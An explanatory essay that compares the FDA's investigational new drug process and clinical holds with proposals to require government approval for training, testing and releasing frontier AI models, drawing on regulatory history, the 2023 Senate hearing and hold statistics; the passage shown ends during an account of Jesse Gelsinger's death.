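# Investigational Drug Review and Marketing Approval as a Model for Gating AI Training and Release

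## Two permissions in drug law and the AI debate that borrows them

In the United States, a company needs two permissions to bring a new medicine to patients. Before the company tests the drug on people, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a chance to block the trials. Later, the agency reviews the trial results and decides whether the company may sell the drug. Since 2023, some scientists, executives and politicians have proposed an "FDA for AI" that would examine the most capable AI models in a similar way. Most of them have had the second permission in mind. The first has received much less attention, although it governs everything that happens to patients before the drug is sold.

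### A ban and an exemption from it

Both permissions come from one prohibition. Under the new-drug section of the U.S. Code's *Food and Drugs* title, nobody may send a new drug into interstate commerce unless it has an approved application in effect. The application must include full reports of investigations into whether the drug is safe and effective. With this rule alone, a company could not get approval without testing the drug in people, and could not ship the drug to the doctors who would test it without approval.

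A company that wants to test an unapproved drug in people files an investigational new drug application, or IND. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Investigational New Drug Application* (1987), a drug with an IND in effect is exempt from the approval requirement, and its maker may ship it for clinical trials. The regulations still list an older name for the filing, "Notice of Claimed Investigational Exemption for a New Drug", which describes the mechanism better. No trial may begin until the IND is in effect, which normally happens if the FDA raises no objection within 30 days. To sell the drug, the company files a separate marketing application, either a new drug application (NDA) or, for biological products such as vaccines, a biologics license application (BLA).

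The exemption is narrow. A company with an IND may not promote the drug as safe or effective for the use under study, distribute it commercially, or test the market with it. It may not drag out a trial once the results seem good enough to support a marketing application. It needs the FDA's written authorisation before charging patients for the drug, and in a trial it can recover only the direct costs of supplying the drug. Without such rules, a company could use a very large, very long "trial" to sell the drug.

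The IND rules also exempt a drug that its maker intends solely for use in test tubes or laboratory animals, provided the maker follows certain shipping conditions. A company can therefore invent a compound, manufacture it and give it to rats without an IND. The requirement begins with the first human subject. The Code of Federal Regulations defines a clinical investigation as any experiment that involves giving a drug to, or using it on, one or more human subjects, and it counts every use of a drug as an experiment except the use of a marketed drug in ordinary medical practice.

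### How the two permissions arose

For a long time, federal law required neither permission. According to Smith's *Assuring the Safety of New Drugs*, before 1938 a company could market a new drug without consulting any federal agency, and the Food and Drugs Act of 1906 covered only adulterated or mislabelled drugs that were already in distribution. Vaccines were a partial exception, under a 1902 law. Clark Stanley's case illustrates how little protection this offered. He was selling his snake-oil liniment by the 1893 Chicago World's Fair. Government chemists tested it in 1916 and found mostly mineral oil, and Stanley paid a $20 fine.

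That story comes from Emilia Javorsky, a physician-scientist at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies. Javorsky's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* then describes the disaster that changed the law. In 1937 a badly prepared medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, killed more than 100 people in the United States, many of them children. Basic safety tests would have revealed the danger, but no law required them. A year later Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which gave the FDA the power to review drugs before they reached the market.

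The 1938 act contained both permissions in an early and rather weak form. A marketing application took effect automatically after a waiting period unless the government intervened. The same section allowed an exemption for drugs under investigation, but Congress had not yet specified what a company had to show before testing a drug on people.

The next push came from thalidomide, a sleeping pill that went on sale in Germany in 1957 and that doctors also gave to pregnant women for morning sickness. When the American application reached Frances Kelsey in 1960, she was in her first month as an FDA reviewer, and companies were already selling the drug in dozens of countries. Kelsey knew of reports of nerve damage in long-term users and thought the safety data inadequate. She kept refusing to let the application through, despite dozens of visits from the American licensee. In 1961 reports of severe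 birth defects began to arrive from Europe. Javorsky gives an estimate of at least 10,000 affected children. Review before sale had kept thalidomide off the American market, but because the law permitted sale by default, this depended on one reviewer continuing to object.

The U.S. Congress, in the *Drug Amendments of 1962*, then tightened both permissions. On the marketing side, companies now had to show that a drug worked as well as that it was safe, and the government had to approve it affirmatively. On the trial side, Congress authorised the government to attach conditions to the investigational exemption:

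- before any testing in people, the company would submit reports of preclinical tests, including tests on animals, "adequate to justify the proposed clinical testing";
- each doctor running a trial would sign an agreement to supervise the patients and not to pass the drug on to anyone else;
- the company would keep records and report its data, so that the government could judge the drug if a marketing application followed.

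Congress left these three conditions to the government's discretion but made a fourth compulsory. Doctors had to promise to tell patients that the drug was experimental and to get their consent, except where the doctors thought this infeasible or against the patient's interests.

The FDA acted quickly after President Kennedy signed the amendments on 10 October 1962. By 8 January 1963, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Requirements regarding certain radioactive drugs* (2014), its commissioner was already exempting radioactive drugs from the investigational rules. The current IND regulations date from a rewritten text that the FDA published on 19 March 1987 and has amended piecemeal since.

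Javorsky more or less treats this history as scandal producing regulation. Carpenter and Ezell, in *An FDA for AI?* (2024), give science a larger part. Congress could demand well-controlled trials in 1962 partly because pharmacologists and statisticians had by then worked out how to run them. They say the American system took most of a century to develop and began with no veto over ordinary drugs, which matters for anyone who hopes to copy the finished version.

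### Who does what in a trial

Drug law divides the work of a trial between a sponsor and an investigator. The sponsor initiates the trial and takes responsibility for it. A sponsor can be a pharmaceutical company, a university, a government agency or a single person, and need not have discovered the drug. The investigator, typically a physician, conducts the trial, and subjects receive the drug under the investigator's immediate direction. Only an individual can be both sponsor and investigator, so when a company runs a trial with its own staff, the company is the sponsor and the employees are the investigators.

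A subject is any person who takes part in the trial, whether a patient or a healthy volunteer. Some subjects receive the drug, and others, called controls, go without it so that the investigators have a comparison. An ethics committee called the institutional review board (IRB) must approve the trial and keep it under review to protect the subjects' rights, safety and well-being. The sponsor therefore has to satisfy at least two outside bodies, the FDA and the IRB.

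### Approval regulation

Drug review follows a general pattern that Carpenter and Ezell call approval regulation, which they define as having two linked parts. A regulator first requires a firm to run tests before some further activity, such as releasing a product. The regulator then uses the test data to decide whether the firm may carry out all or part of that activity.

Drug-style regulation requires both testing and government approval. A duty to test or to publish test results, on its own, leaves the decision with the firm. Carpenter and Ezell give the example of President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked by his successor, which required developers of certain powerful models to report test results to the government but did not require them to get approval before proceeding. A licence alone restricts entry but does not necessarily produce any evidence about the product.

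Linking the two permissions changes how firms behave. The regulator usually sets a higher bar for launching a product than the firm would set for itself, so the firm tests more than it otherwise would, and in the way the regulator prefers. A drug company also earns most from its newest products, so it will return to the same agency with its next drug and has reason to keep a good reputation there. The main cost of such a regime is the experiments, which are much more expensive than the decision that follows them.

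Carpenter and Ezell describe a veto over part or all of a firm's research and development, so the definition doesn't limit the veto to the point of sale. Drug law uses this pattern twice. A firm submits preclinical evidence to get permission to run clinical trials, then submits the trial results to get permission to market the drug.

### The stages of AI development

Where a veto might apply in AI depends on how companies make frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

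In the first stage, pretraining, the developer uses a great many chips in large datacentres to train the model on an enormous quantity of text and other data. This process adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. The weights are stored in computer files, which anyone who obtains them can copy. Reinforcement learning (RL) usually follows. The model attempts tasks, sometimes with tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. A scoring procedure grades the attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

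In internal testing, the developer tries to find out what the model can do and how it goes wrong. One common method is red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke harmful behaviour. In internal deployment, the company's own staff use the model for real work, such as writing software. They may do so while testing is still under way, or with a model that the company never releases. External release gives access to people outside the developer, either by offering the model to a few selected customers or the general public, or by publishing its weights.

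These stages overlap and repeat, and there can be a long gap between the end of training and release. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the U.S. Senate in May 2023 that the company had spent well over six months testing and adjusting GPT-4 after it finished training the model. After release, other companies can train a model further or build software around it that lets it do more.

### Calls for an "FDA for AI"

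Altman was speaking at a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on 16 May 2023 that brought the drug comparison to wide attention. Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three specific rules. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, first suggested "a safety review like we use with the FDA prior to widespread deployment". He argued that if a company is going to introduce something to 100 million people, somebody has to look at it first. He also wanted an agency that would monitor products after release and could recall them, and public money for research into more trustworthy systems.

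Later in the hearing, Senator Mazie Hirono asked Marcus what kind of scheme he had in mind. He said he leaned towards the FDA "at least as part of it", but stressed that he was no expert on agencies. To get a licence, a developer would have to make a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the product is acceptably safe) and explain why the benefits outweigh the harms. Outsiders with scientific expertise would then judge whether the developer had addressed enough. In *Replies to Senate Queries*, Marcus (2023) added that companies should pay for inspections, such as random or periodic audits, and that enforcement mechanisms should back these up.

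This proposal requires review based on how many people a product will reach. Marcus's reviewers would not examine a model that a company trained, tested and used internally for a year but never released.

The other witnesses differed on when regulation should apply. Altman proposed an agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". He thought the easiest threshold would be the amount of computing power that goes into a model, though he preferred one based on what the model can do. A computing threshold could in principle apply before training starts, since a developer has to plan for the computing power it will use. But the tests he described to the U.S. Senate were ones a model would have to pass before deployment, so it is unclear how early he meant the agency to intervene. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted regulation at the point where "technology meets society",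 and wanted to build on existing agencies.

Most later calls have kept Marcus's emphasis on release. Javorsky asks for mandatory safety testing before deployment, with the burden of proof on the developer. She also thinks some incidents during development may warrant a report to the authorities, and she cites a remark by OpenAI that independent review before training starts might at some point become important. Other proposals address development directly. Carpenter and Ezell list schemes to license the development of models, their deployment, or the running of large datacentres.

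Carpenter and Ezell doubt that approval regulation, in any simple form, suits current frontier AI, but they do not call it impossible. They consider an earlier gate, before any deployment, because of the risk of theft. There is little risk that someone will steal and use a drug that failed in development, but a model's weights are worth stealing even if the company never releases the model. They therefore ask, without settling the question, whether a developer should need approval for a large training run, for certain later modifications, or for operating the datacentre that holds the model.

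Drug law requires permission, through the IND, before a drug is first tested in humans, because a trial can injure people even if the drug is never sold. It does not require permission to invent the molecule. AI development has no step that obviously matches the first human trial. The developer's staff may be the only people who use a model for months, and a training run has no subjects in the legal sense, yet a model that has access to tools, or whose weights can be stolen, might harm people who never agreed to take part. Whether anyone should check a model before release is a separate question from whether training, internal testing or internal use is enough like a clinical trial that a developer should need permission to begin it, and from what a permission system should do where the analogy fails.

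## The application to begin human trials

An investigational new drug application (IND) is a plan for testing a drug on people, together with the evidence that the plan is reasonably safe. The sponsor has usually done a good deal of laboratory and animal work before filing one. The Code of Federal Regulations sets out the contents in a fixed order, but the amount of detail depends on how novel the drug is, how much research already exists, the known or suspected risks, and how far development has progressed.

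### What the sponsor files

The cover sheet consists mostly of promises. The sponsor promises not to begin any trial until an IND covering it is in effect, and to submit each study to an IRB (an ethics committee). The sponsor also names the person who will monitor the trials and the people who will evaluate safety information. Because the sponsor only has to promise IRB review when it applies, the IRB and the FDA can review the same trial at the same time.

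The general investigational plan comes next and covers the coming year. The sponsor explains why the drug is worth studying, which disease it is meant to treat, what kinds of trials the sponsor will run and roughly how many patients will receive the drug. The sponsor must also identify any especially serious risk that animal results or earlier trials suggest. If safety or effectiveness problems have ended trials or sales of the drug in another country, the sponsor must name the country and give the reason.

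The protocol is the plan for a single study. The sponsor states who may take part, how many people it expects to enrol, how it will choose the dose, the highest dose it plans to give and how long each person will take the drug. The protocol also lists the measurements and tests that investigators will use to watch for harm, and each investigator's qualifications. For a first trial, the protocol can outline most of this and needs full detail only on the parts critical to safety, such as blood tests. Protocols for later trials must describe every aspect of the study.

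The doctors who will give the drug usually get a separate document, the investigator's brochure. It summarises what the drug is, its effects in animals and (if known) in humans, how the body absorbs and eliminates it, and which side effects to expect.

The FDA can learn little from animal results if the pills in the trial differ from the substance the animals received, so the application includes a manufacturing section. In it, the sponsor describes what the drug contains, who makes it and how, and how the maker checks its identity, strength, quality and purity. The sponsor must also show that the drug will stay stable throughout the trial, so a very short trial needs less stability data. The FDA expects the manufacturing process to change as the sponsor moves from small to large batches, and it does not ask for final specifications until the end of the investigational stage.

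The pharmacology and toxicology section contains the most important evidence for a first human trial. In it, the sponsor reports the animal and laboratory studies from which it "has concluded that it is reasonably safe" to go ahead. The sponsor must name the people who evaluated the studies and reached that conclusion, give their qualifications, and say where the FDA can inspect the records. For each toxicology study that mainly supports the safety of the trial, the sponsor must supply a full table of the data, not just a summary. If a study did not follow the federal rules on good laboratory practice, the sponsor must explain why.

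Finally, the sponsor reports any earlier human experience with the drug, including trials and sales abroad. Some drugs need extra material. For example, if people might abuse a drug, its sponsor must describe the relevant studies of abuse and dependence.

Some sponsors don't have to produce all of this themselves. A university doctor who wants to use a company's experimental drug as a research tool can refer to that company's IND if the company agrees. The FDA can also waive a requirement if the waiver would not expose subjects to a significant and unreasonable risk.

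### Permission by default

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug* (2011), an investigational new drug application (IND) goes into effect 30 days after the FDA receives it, unless the agency tells the sponsor that the trials are subject to a clinical hold. The FDA can let the trials begin sooner. According to FindLaw's copy of the rule, current as of January 2025, the sponsor may ship the drug to the investigators named in the IND after the same 30 days, or earlier if the FDA authorises it.

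The 30-day waiting period starts when the FDA receives the application. Advarra, a company that runs IRBs, explains in *How the IND 30-day Hold Impacts Clinical Trial Activities* that the FDA sends an acknowledgement giving the date of receipt. After that, the sponsor may hear nothing more. WCG, which also runs IRBs, describes the usual signal to proceed as "no news is good news" in *Can a Protocol Get IRB Approval During the 30-Day IND Waiting Period*.

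An IND can take effect without any decision by the FDA, whereas approving a drug for sale requires the agency to decide that the evidence meets a legal standard. Lawyers and journalists sometimes say that the FDA "approved" a trial, which is therefore misleading. An outsider can conclude little from 30 days of silence. The FDA received the application and did not impose a hold, and because its reviewers are supposed to protect the subjects, they probably saw no danger serious enough to justify stopping the trial.

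The FDA can let a trial begin without finding that the drug is safe or effective. It is the sponsor who concludes that the trial is reasonably safe. Even if the FDA does not object to the application, it may later reject the results or intervene once the trial has started. Every package of the drug must carry a caution that federal law limits it to investigational use.

The default also determines what happens when the agency is short of staff. If reviewers run out of time, a trial awaiting IND review can begin, but a drug awaiting marketing approval stays off the market. Congress ended permission by default for drug sales in 1962, but first trials still work this way. The difference is defensible as long as the harm stays inside the trial, because a first trial exposes a few dozen closely watched people and a launch can expose millions.

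In one case, drug law reverses the default that a trial may begin if the regulator stays silent. A sponsor that wants to run certain emergency trials without the subjects' consent must file a separate IND and wait for written authorisation.

### Three phases and a widening review

The Code of Federal Regulations divides the testing of a new drug into three phases. They usually follow one another but may overlap.

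Phase 1 begins with the first human dose and generally involves 20 to 80 patients or healthy volunteers. The investigators study how the body handles the drug, which side effects appear as the dose rises, and, if possible, whether there are early signs that the drug works. They aim to learn enough to design a good Phase 2 trial.

In Phase 2, investigators give the drug to patients who have the disease, usually no more than several hundred. These trials test whether the drug works and look for common short-term side effects. They typically have a control group.

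Phase 3 starts once there is preliminary evidence that the drug works. It usually involves several hundred to several thousand people, and it provides the information the FDA needs to weigh benefits against risks and the information doctors need on the label.

Small trials miss rare harms. If a side effect affects one person in 1,000, the chance of seeing at least one case is about 8% in a trial of 80 people and about 95% in a trial of 3,000. A Phase 1 trial that finds no harm can show that a drug doesn't poison most people who take it, but it is weak evidence about uncommon harms.

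The FDA's main objective in every phase is to protect the subjects' safety and rights, and its Phase 1 review concentrates on safety. In Phases 2 and 3, reviewers also assess the scientific quality of the trials and whether the data are likely to meet the legal standard for marketing. The FDA might therefore allow a rather uninformative Phase 1 trial that looked safe, but object to an equally safe Phase 3 trial that could not show whether the drug worked.

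The rules on changing a protocol follow the same pattern. In Phase 1, a sponsor must file an amendment before making a change that significantly affects safety, but it can wait to report other design changes in its annual report. In Phases 2 and 3, it must also file an amendment before making a change that significantly affects the study's scope or scientific quality.

### One application for several phases

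A sponsor may file one IND for one phase or for several, and can add later trials to the same IND. Drug law therefore does not require a new application and a new decision before each of the three phases.

To add a trial, the sponsor files a protocol amendment. The new trial may start once the sponsor has submitted the protocol to the FDA and the IRB has approved it, in either order. There is no new 30-day wait. The sponsor can ask the FDA specific questions in the amendment but need not wait for the answers.

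The same two conditions apply to significant changes in a trial that is already running. Such changes include raising the dose beyond the current protocol, enrolling many more subjects, and dropping a control group or a safety test. The one exception is a change that removes an apparent immediate hazard to subjects, which the sponsor can make at once and report to the FDA and the IRB afterwards.

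This arrangement gives sponsors a lot of freedom. In *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations Part 3*, part of its explanation of the IND rules, the FDA acknowledged that its reviewers have little time to decide whether studies should begin or continue, and that sponsors may significantly change the direction or scope of a study once it is under way. The agency said it designed the clinical hold procedures for quick decisions for this reason.

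After the first 30 days, the FDA relies much less on withholding permission and much more on its power to stop a trial. It also has indirect influence, because a sponsor that ignores the reviewers' criticism of a Phase 3 design may spend years collecting data that the agency will later reject. The IND therefore has one compulsory wait at the start, followed by a duty to keep filing. Rules that made AI developers wait for a regulator before every new stage would be stricter than the drug model.

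### From filing to Phase 2

In a hypothetical case, a small company files an IND for a gout pill that nobody has ever taken. The IND includes a protocol for a Phase 1 trial in 40 healthy volunteers.

| Date | What happens | Who can stop it at this point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | The FDA receives the IND, and the 30 days begin. | The FDA, by imposing a hold. The company can also withdraw. |
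| 16 March | The IRB approves the Phase 1 protocol. Nobody may take the pill yet. | The IRB could have refused. The FDA still has 15 days to impose a hold. |
| 31 March | The FDA has not objected, so the IND takes effect. The company ships the pills to the investigators. | The FDA, the IRB or the company. |
| 6 April | The first volunteer takes a pill. | The FDA can suspend the trial, and the IRB can end its approval. The company or the investigator can stop giving the drug. Each volunteer can drop out. |
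| 12 July | The company wants to go above the planned maximum dose. It sends the FDA an amendment, and the IRB approves the change the same day. | The IRB could have refused. The FDA can impose a hold, but the company need not wait to see whether it will. |
| 10 January 2028 | Phase 1 is over. The company submits a Phase 2 protocol for 200 gout patients under the same IND. | The IRB, which has not yet approved the trial, and the FDA. |
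| 17 January | The IRB approves the protocol. The Phase 2 trial may begin that day. | The FDA, the IRB, the company or the investigators. Each patient can drop out. |

In this example the FDA had 30 days to consider a trial in 40 people before it could begin, but only seven days to consider one in 200. If the IRB had approved the Phase 2 protocol on 9 January, the company could have started the trial on the day it submitted the protocol to the FDA. The IRB must approve every new trial before it starts, but a trial can go ahead without the FDA's explicit approval if the FDA doesn't object.

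A careful company would probably talk to the FDA before Phase 2, since it needs the agency's goodwill later, but the amendment rule does not require it.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The FDA has recently tried to make first trials quicker to start, mainly because so many have moved abroad. In its *Expedited Investigational New Drug Pilot Program; Request for Information* (2026), the agency noted that China's share of the world's Phase 1 trials passed that of the United States in 2021.

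Some of the changes concern the evidence in an IND. In April 2025 the FDA announced a plan to phase out animal-testing requirements for monoclonal antibodies and some other therapies, according to BioSpace's *HHS debuts ‘unprecedented’ initiative to ‘restore American leadership’ in clinical trials*. AI models and lab-grown human tissue would replace the animals. In June 2026 the government launched a wider programme called Operation TrialBlazer. Under this programme, the FDA is clarifying how much manufacturing data a Phase 1 trial needs, according to *FDA Proposes Expedited Investigational New Drug Pilot Program*, a note from the law firm Arnold & Porter.

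Karim Mikhail, a senior FDA official, argued in the agency's *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026) that sponsors are unsure what the FDA wants because the existing guidance was not written specifically for Phase 1. He said they routinely submit more data than the agency needs because they fear a clinical hold. If he is right, the 30-day default is less permissive than it looks, since the threat of an objection makes sponsors do extra work before they file.

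Under the main new scheme, the Expedited IND Pilot, a "qualified research institution", such as a university hospital or a firm that runs trials, will advise each participating sponsor on the manufacturing, animal and clinical parts of the IND. The FDA will comment on these parts as the sponsor develops them, before the formal filing. It hopes to catch problems early, impose fewer holds and sometimes clear a trial before the 30 days are up. The FDA (2026) announced the final design on 15 September and is accepting applications to join until 30 October.

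The pilot is voluntary and does not change the permission needed to begin a trial. The 30-day review still begins only when the FDA receives the complete IND, and Sarah Wicks (2026), in *FDA’s Expedited IND Pilot Comes Into Focus*, describes the pilot as rethinking what happens before that point. Mondaq's *FDA Opens Applications For New Pilot To Shorten Drug Approval Times* confirms that the legal standards for reviewing an IND stay the same and that the FDA alone decides whether a trial may proceed.

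The pilot may not save much time. Harpreet Singh, a former head of an FDA cancer division, told BioSpace in *Biotech leaders call for streamlining of INDs as FDA's Trialblazer rolls out* that the major delays in early trials occur at the trial sites rather than at the agency. The FDA partly agrees. It wants IRB review and contracts with hospitals to go ahead during its own review, and it acknowledged at a webinar in August that some of the biggest time savings may come from those steps.

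The research institutions are meant to give independent advice, but each one works as a partner of the sponsor whose application it assesses, and the FDA expects sponsors to pay them directly once the pilot ends. The agency asked the public how to keep the institutions' reviews objective. The National Center for Health Research's *Expedited Investigational New Drug (IND) Pilot Program* (2026), a comment from a nonprofit that studies medical products, opposed the pilot as proposed but accepted that such partnerships could improve applications.

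Two other proposals would go much further. FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget is Chock-Full of Legislative Proposals* reports that the FDA's 2027 budget request asked Congress to create a "Clinical Trial Notification Pathway" as an alternative to the IND. A House committee encouraged a pilot modelled on Australia, according to The FDA Group's *House Appropriators Tell FDA to Accelerate its IND Sign-Off*, a consultancy newsletter that relies on a report in Endpoints News. Under the pilot, IRBs at academic medical centres would review lower-risk trials, with outside help where needed, in place of a full FDA sign-off. When the newsletter came out, the Senate had not taken up its version of the bill.

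Under Australia's notification scheme, sponsors can begin dosing within five to six weeks, and the regulator does not review the study data beforehand, according to Mondaq's *The Race For Clinical Trials*. An American sponsor waits 30 days so that the FDA can object. Under a scheme like Australia's, the ethics committee would be the only outside body to examine the trial before the first volunteer takes the drug.

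## The clinical hold

A clinical hold is an FDA order that delays a proposed trial or suspends a running one. A full hold stops every trial under an IND, while a partial hold stops only some of them or part of a protocol (Pink Sheet, *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline*). In September 2026 the FDA placed a partial hold on opakalim, Biohaven's experimental epilepsy drug. The hold affected a study that some analysts thought the drug would need for approval (Alvarado, 2026, *FDA places partial hold on Biohaven’s epilepsy drug*).

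If a trial has not started, a hold bars anyone from giving the drug to subjects. If it is already running, the investigators may not start new subjects on the drug and should take existing patients off it, unless the FDA lets those patients continue for their own safety. *Responding to a Clinical Hold* (2024), a guide from the National Institutes of Health, notes that the FDA may allow treatment to continue if the potential benefits outweigh the risks.

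### The grounds for a hold

The FDA needs a specific reason to impose a hold. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, it can stop a Phase 1 trial if it finds any of the following:

- subjects face, or would face, "an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury";
- the investigators lack the training and experience to run the trial;
- the investigator's brochure is misleading, wrong or materially incomplete;
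- the IND does not contain enough information to assess the risks to subjects;
- the drug is for a life-threatening disease, and the trial excludes men or women who could have children because the drug might harm their fertility or their offspring.

The ground about missing information is especially important because it lets the FDA stop a trial without showing that the drug is dangerous, if the sponsor has not supplied enough evidence to judge the danger. So although permission comes by default, the sponsor still has to produce the evidence. The ground about fertility is meant to stop sponsors from excluding people from trials of drugs that might save their lives. It has exceptions, such as when a parallel trial accepts the excluded group.

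In Phases 2 and 3, the FDA can also impose a hold if the plan is "clearly deficient in design to meet its stated objectives". This lets the agency enforce its scientific review of later trials, in which several hundred patients might otherwise take a risk for very little knowledge. Because the deficiency must be clear, the agency cannot impose a hold merely because a reviewer would have preferred a different design.

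The FDA has more reasons available for stopping studies that are not designed to be adequate and well controlled. For example, it can stop one that is drawing patients away from a better trial, and its commissioner can stop one on the broad ground that it would not be in the public interest.

FDA's *IND Application Procedures* gives examples of what goes wrong in practice. A drug may contain impurities that could be a health hazard, or may not stay chemically stable throughout the trial. The animal studies may not support the dose the sponsor wants to give people. One example concerns only the dosing schedule. If a drug could well cause an unpredictable acute reaction, the sponsor should not dose all the subjects at once.

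### The reports that lead to a hold

The FDA depends on investigators and sponsors to report injuries because it does not watch trials directly. An investigator must immediately tell the sponsor about any serious adverse event, whether or not the investigator thinks the drug caused it. Serious events include death, life-threatening conditions, hospitalization, lasting disability and birth defects. The investigator also assesses whether there is a reasonable possibility that the drug caused the event.

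The sponsor then has to decide whether to report the event to the FDA. The Code of Federal Regulations requires it to report a suspected reaction that is both serious and unexpected. A reaction is unexpected if the investigator's brochure does not list it, or lists only a milder or vaguer version. For example, the death of liver tissue is unexpected if the brochure mentions only raised liver enzymes.

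"Suspected" means that some evidence suggests the drug caused the event. A single case is enough for an uncommon injury that drugs are well known to cause, such as liver damage. For events that are common in the patients being studied even without the drug, such as heart attacks in a trial of elderly people, the sponsor has to check whether they occur more often in the group taking the drug than in the comparison group.

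The sponsor has 15 calendar days to send the report to the FDA and to every investigator using the drug. The same deadline applies to worrying results from animal tests or other studies, and to a clinically important rise in the rate of a known serious reaction. If an unexpected suspected reaction is fatal or life-threatening, the sponsor must notify the FDA within 7 calendar days.

The two deadlines also start at different moments. The 15 days run from when the sponsor decides that the information qualifies for a report, and the seven days run from when the sponsor first receives the information. A slow decision therefore delays the 15-day report, although the sponsor must review safety information promptly.

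A report does not count as an admission that the drug caused the harm, and the sponsor may still deny it, which removes one reason to keep quiet. If the sponsor itself concludes that the drug poses an unreasonable and significant risk, it must stop the trials concerned without waiting for the FDA to act. It must do so as soon as possible, and at most five working days after deciding that they should stop.

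### From the order to a restart or termination

Unless patients face immediate and serious risk, the FDA discusses a problem with the sponsor and tries to resolve it before issuing a hold. Until it issues one, its comments on an IND are only advice, and the sponsor may lawfully proceed without changing anything. Sponsors therefore don't have to guess whether a reviewer's letter raising concerns is an order.

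The head of the FDA division reviewing the IND usually issues the order and can do so by telephone. The order identifies the trials it covers and briefly gives the reason. The FDA must provide a full written explanation within 30 days.

To restart the trial, the sponsor corrects the problems or otherwise satisfies the FDA that the trial can proceed. Once the sponsor has asked in writing for the FDA to lift the hold and has answered every issue, the FDA has 30 calendar days to reply with its decision and reasons. Sending more material during those 30 days can delay the decision, because FDA guidance lets reviewers either consider the material in the time remaining or start a new 30-day period.

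If the FDA misses its deadline, the trial remains on hold until the agency allows the sponsor to resume. Under a new IND, by contrast, a trial may begin if the FDA does not respond in time. A trial therefore needs the FDA's explicit permission only after someone has identified a problem.

A sponsor that disagrees with a hold can ask the FDA to reconsider, starting with the division that imposed it, and can request a meeting with more senior officials. It can suggest that the agency consult outside experts, and the agency may refer a major scientific dispute to an advisory committee. An ombudsman handles procedural complaints. These routes all stay within the FDA, but a company can also go to court. Pink Sheet reports that Regenxbio, a gene therapy developer, sued in November 2019 over two holds that it said had come without warning or a reasoned explanation. The FDA removed the hold in January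 2020.

If every trial under an IND stays on hold for a year or more, the FDA may make the IND inactive. To revive it, the sponsor must submit a new plan and again wait up to 30 days. If the IND stays inactive for five years, the FDA may terminate it.

Termination is harsher than a clinical hold because the sponsor must end all its trials under the IND and deal with the unused drug. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Termination* section, the FDA can propose to terminate an IND for misconduct as well as danger. Misconduct includes making an untrue statement about something important, selling the drug while claiming to run a trial, and failing to report serious reactions. In Phases 2 and 3, the FDA can also propose termination if there is convincing evidence that the drug does not work.

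The sponsor normally has 30 days to answer and loses the IND if it does not. If the FDA rejects the answer, the sponsor has ten days to ask for a hearing. If there is an immediate and substantial danger to health, the FDA terminates the IND at once and offers the hearing afterwards.

### How often the FDA uses holds

Most first applications go through. In fiscal year 2013, the FDA's drug centre received 1,410 new INDs and put 125 of them, or 8.9%, on hold within the first 30 days. More than half of those became active within a year.

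The agency's biologics centre, which reviews vaccines and gene therapies, has been stricter at times. RAPS's *FDA official offers insights on clinical holds, use of AI at CBER* (2024) gives the centre's hold rate as 26% of INDs in fiscal 2021, 22% in 2022, 13% in 2023 and 8.4% by the third quarter of 2024. According to FDA figures cited by Outsourced Pharma (2024), the agency placed 126 of the 585 new cell and gene therapy INDs between 2021 and 2023, about 22%, on hold within 30 days.

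New biological products are unlikely to have become three times safer in three years. Christopher Joneckis, the official who presented the centre's rates, credited earlier meetings with sponsors, new internal procedures and better training for reviewers. Inside Health Policy reports that a study by current and former FDA officials also found that a pilot in 2023 and 2024 reduced holds on gene therapies, though some of them were assessing their own work. If Joneckis and the study are right, many of the earlier holds were for problems that reviewers and sponsors could have solved by talking.

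Annual totals are less reliable than these rates. Pink Sheet counted 380 holds (259 full and 121 partial) by the drug centre in fiscal 2022, the most in 12 years and up from 234 in 2018. It counted another 115 by the biologics centre in calendar 2022, for a total of roughly 500. But a Wall Street Journal review, reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, found 747 holds in 2022 up to mid-December. The slightly different periods cannot explain this gap, so I would not rely on either total.

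The reasons for holds seem to change as trials advance. Among the new INDs of fiscal 2013, manufacturing problems were the most common reason, followed by clinical and then toxicology problems. CGTLive (2024) describes a poster on 94 holds from January 2020 to January 2024, evidently a small subset of the total. Clinical data led to 48 of these holds (51%), manufacturing to 27 (29%) and preclinical data to 19 (20%). A likely reason for the difference is that the poster included more trials in which people had already received the drug, and so more injuries.

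Holds on ongoing trials can last for months. Of 33 holds on cell and gene therapies that became public between 2020 and 2022, the FDA lifted about 80%, after an average of 6.2 months. An injury or death was the most common trigger, and the agency most often asked for changes to the protocol.

Critics say that the FDA also uses holds to get more time for review. Marc Scheineson, a lawyer and former FDA official, told Pink Sheet that the agency may start asking questions on the 29th day, and that after several rounds "some trials never go off clinical hold". In a letter from Rep. Guthrie's office (2023), members of Congress told the biologics centre not to use holds to get extra time to review a protocol. The letter also cites an estimate that this centre issues 90% of all holds, which is hard to reconcile with Pink Sheet's count of about a quarter.

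The complaint about time is more plausible. Peter Marks, who then ran the biologics centre, said its workload was one factor in the number of holds. A reviewer who has not finished by day 30 must either let the trial begin or find a ground to stop it, and missing information is a fairly easy one. Permission by default can therefore lead a short-staffed regulator to issue more formal objections.

### The death of Jesse Gelsinger

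Jesse Gelsinger was an 18-year-old from Arizona with a partial deficiency of ornithine transcarbamylase, a liver enzyme that helps the body remove ammonia. He controlled the condition with medicine and a strict diet. In 1999 he volunteered for a Phase 1 gene-therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. Investigators there were using a weakened cold virus to carry a working copy of the gene for the enzyme into the liver. They hoped eventually to treat babies with the severe form of the disease, and did not expect the trial to cure him.

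On 13 September the investigators infused the virus into the artery that supplies the liver. Gelsinger was in the highest-dose group. He had a severe immune reaction, several of his organs failed, and he died on 17 September.

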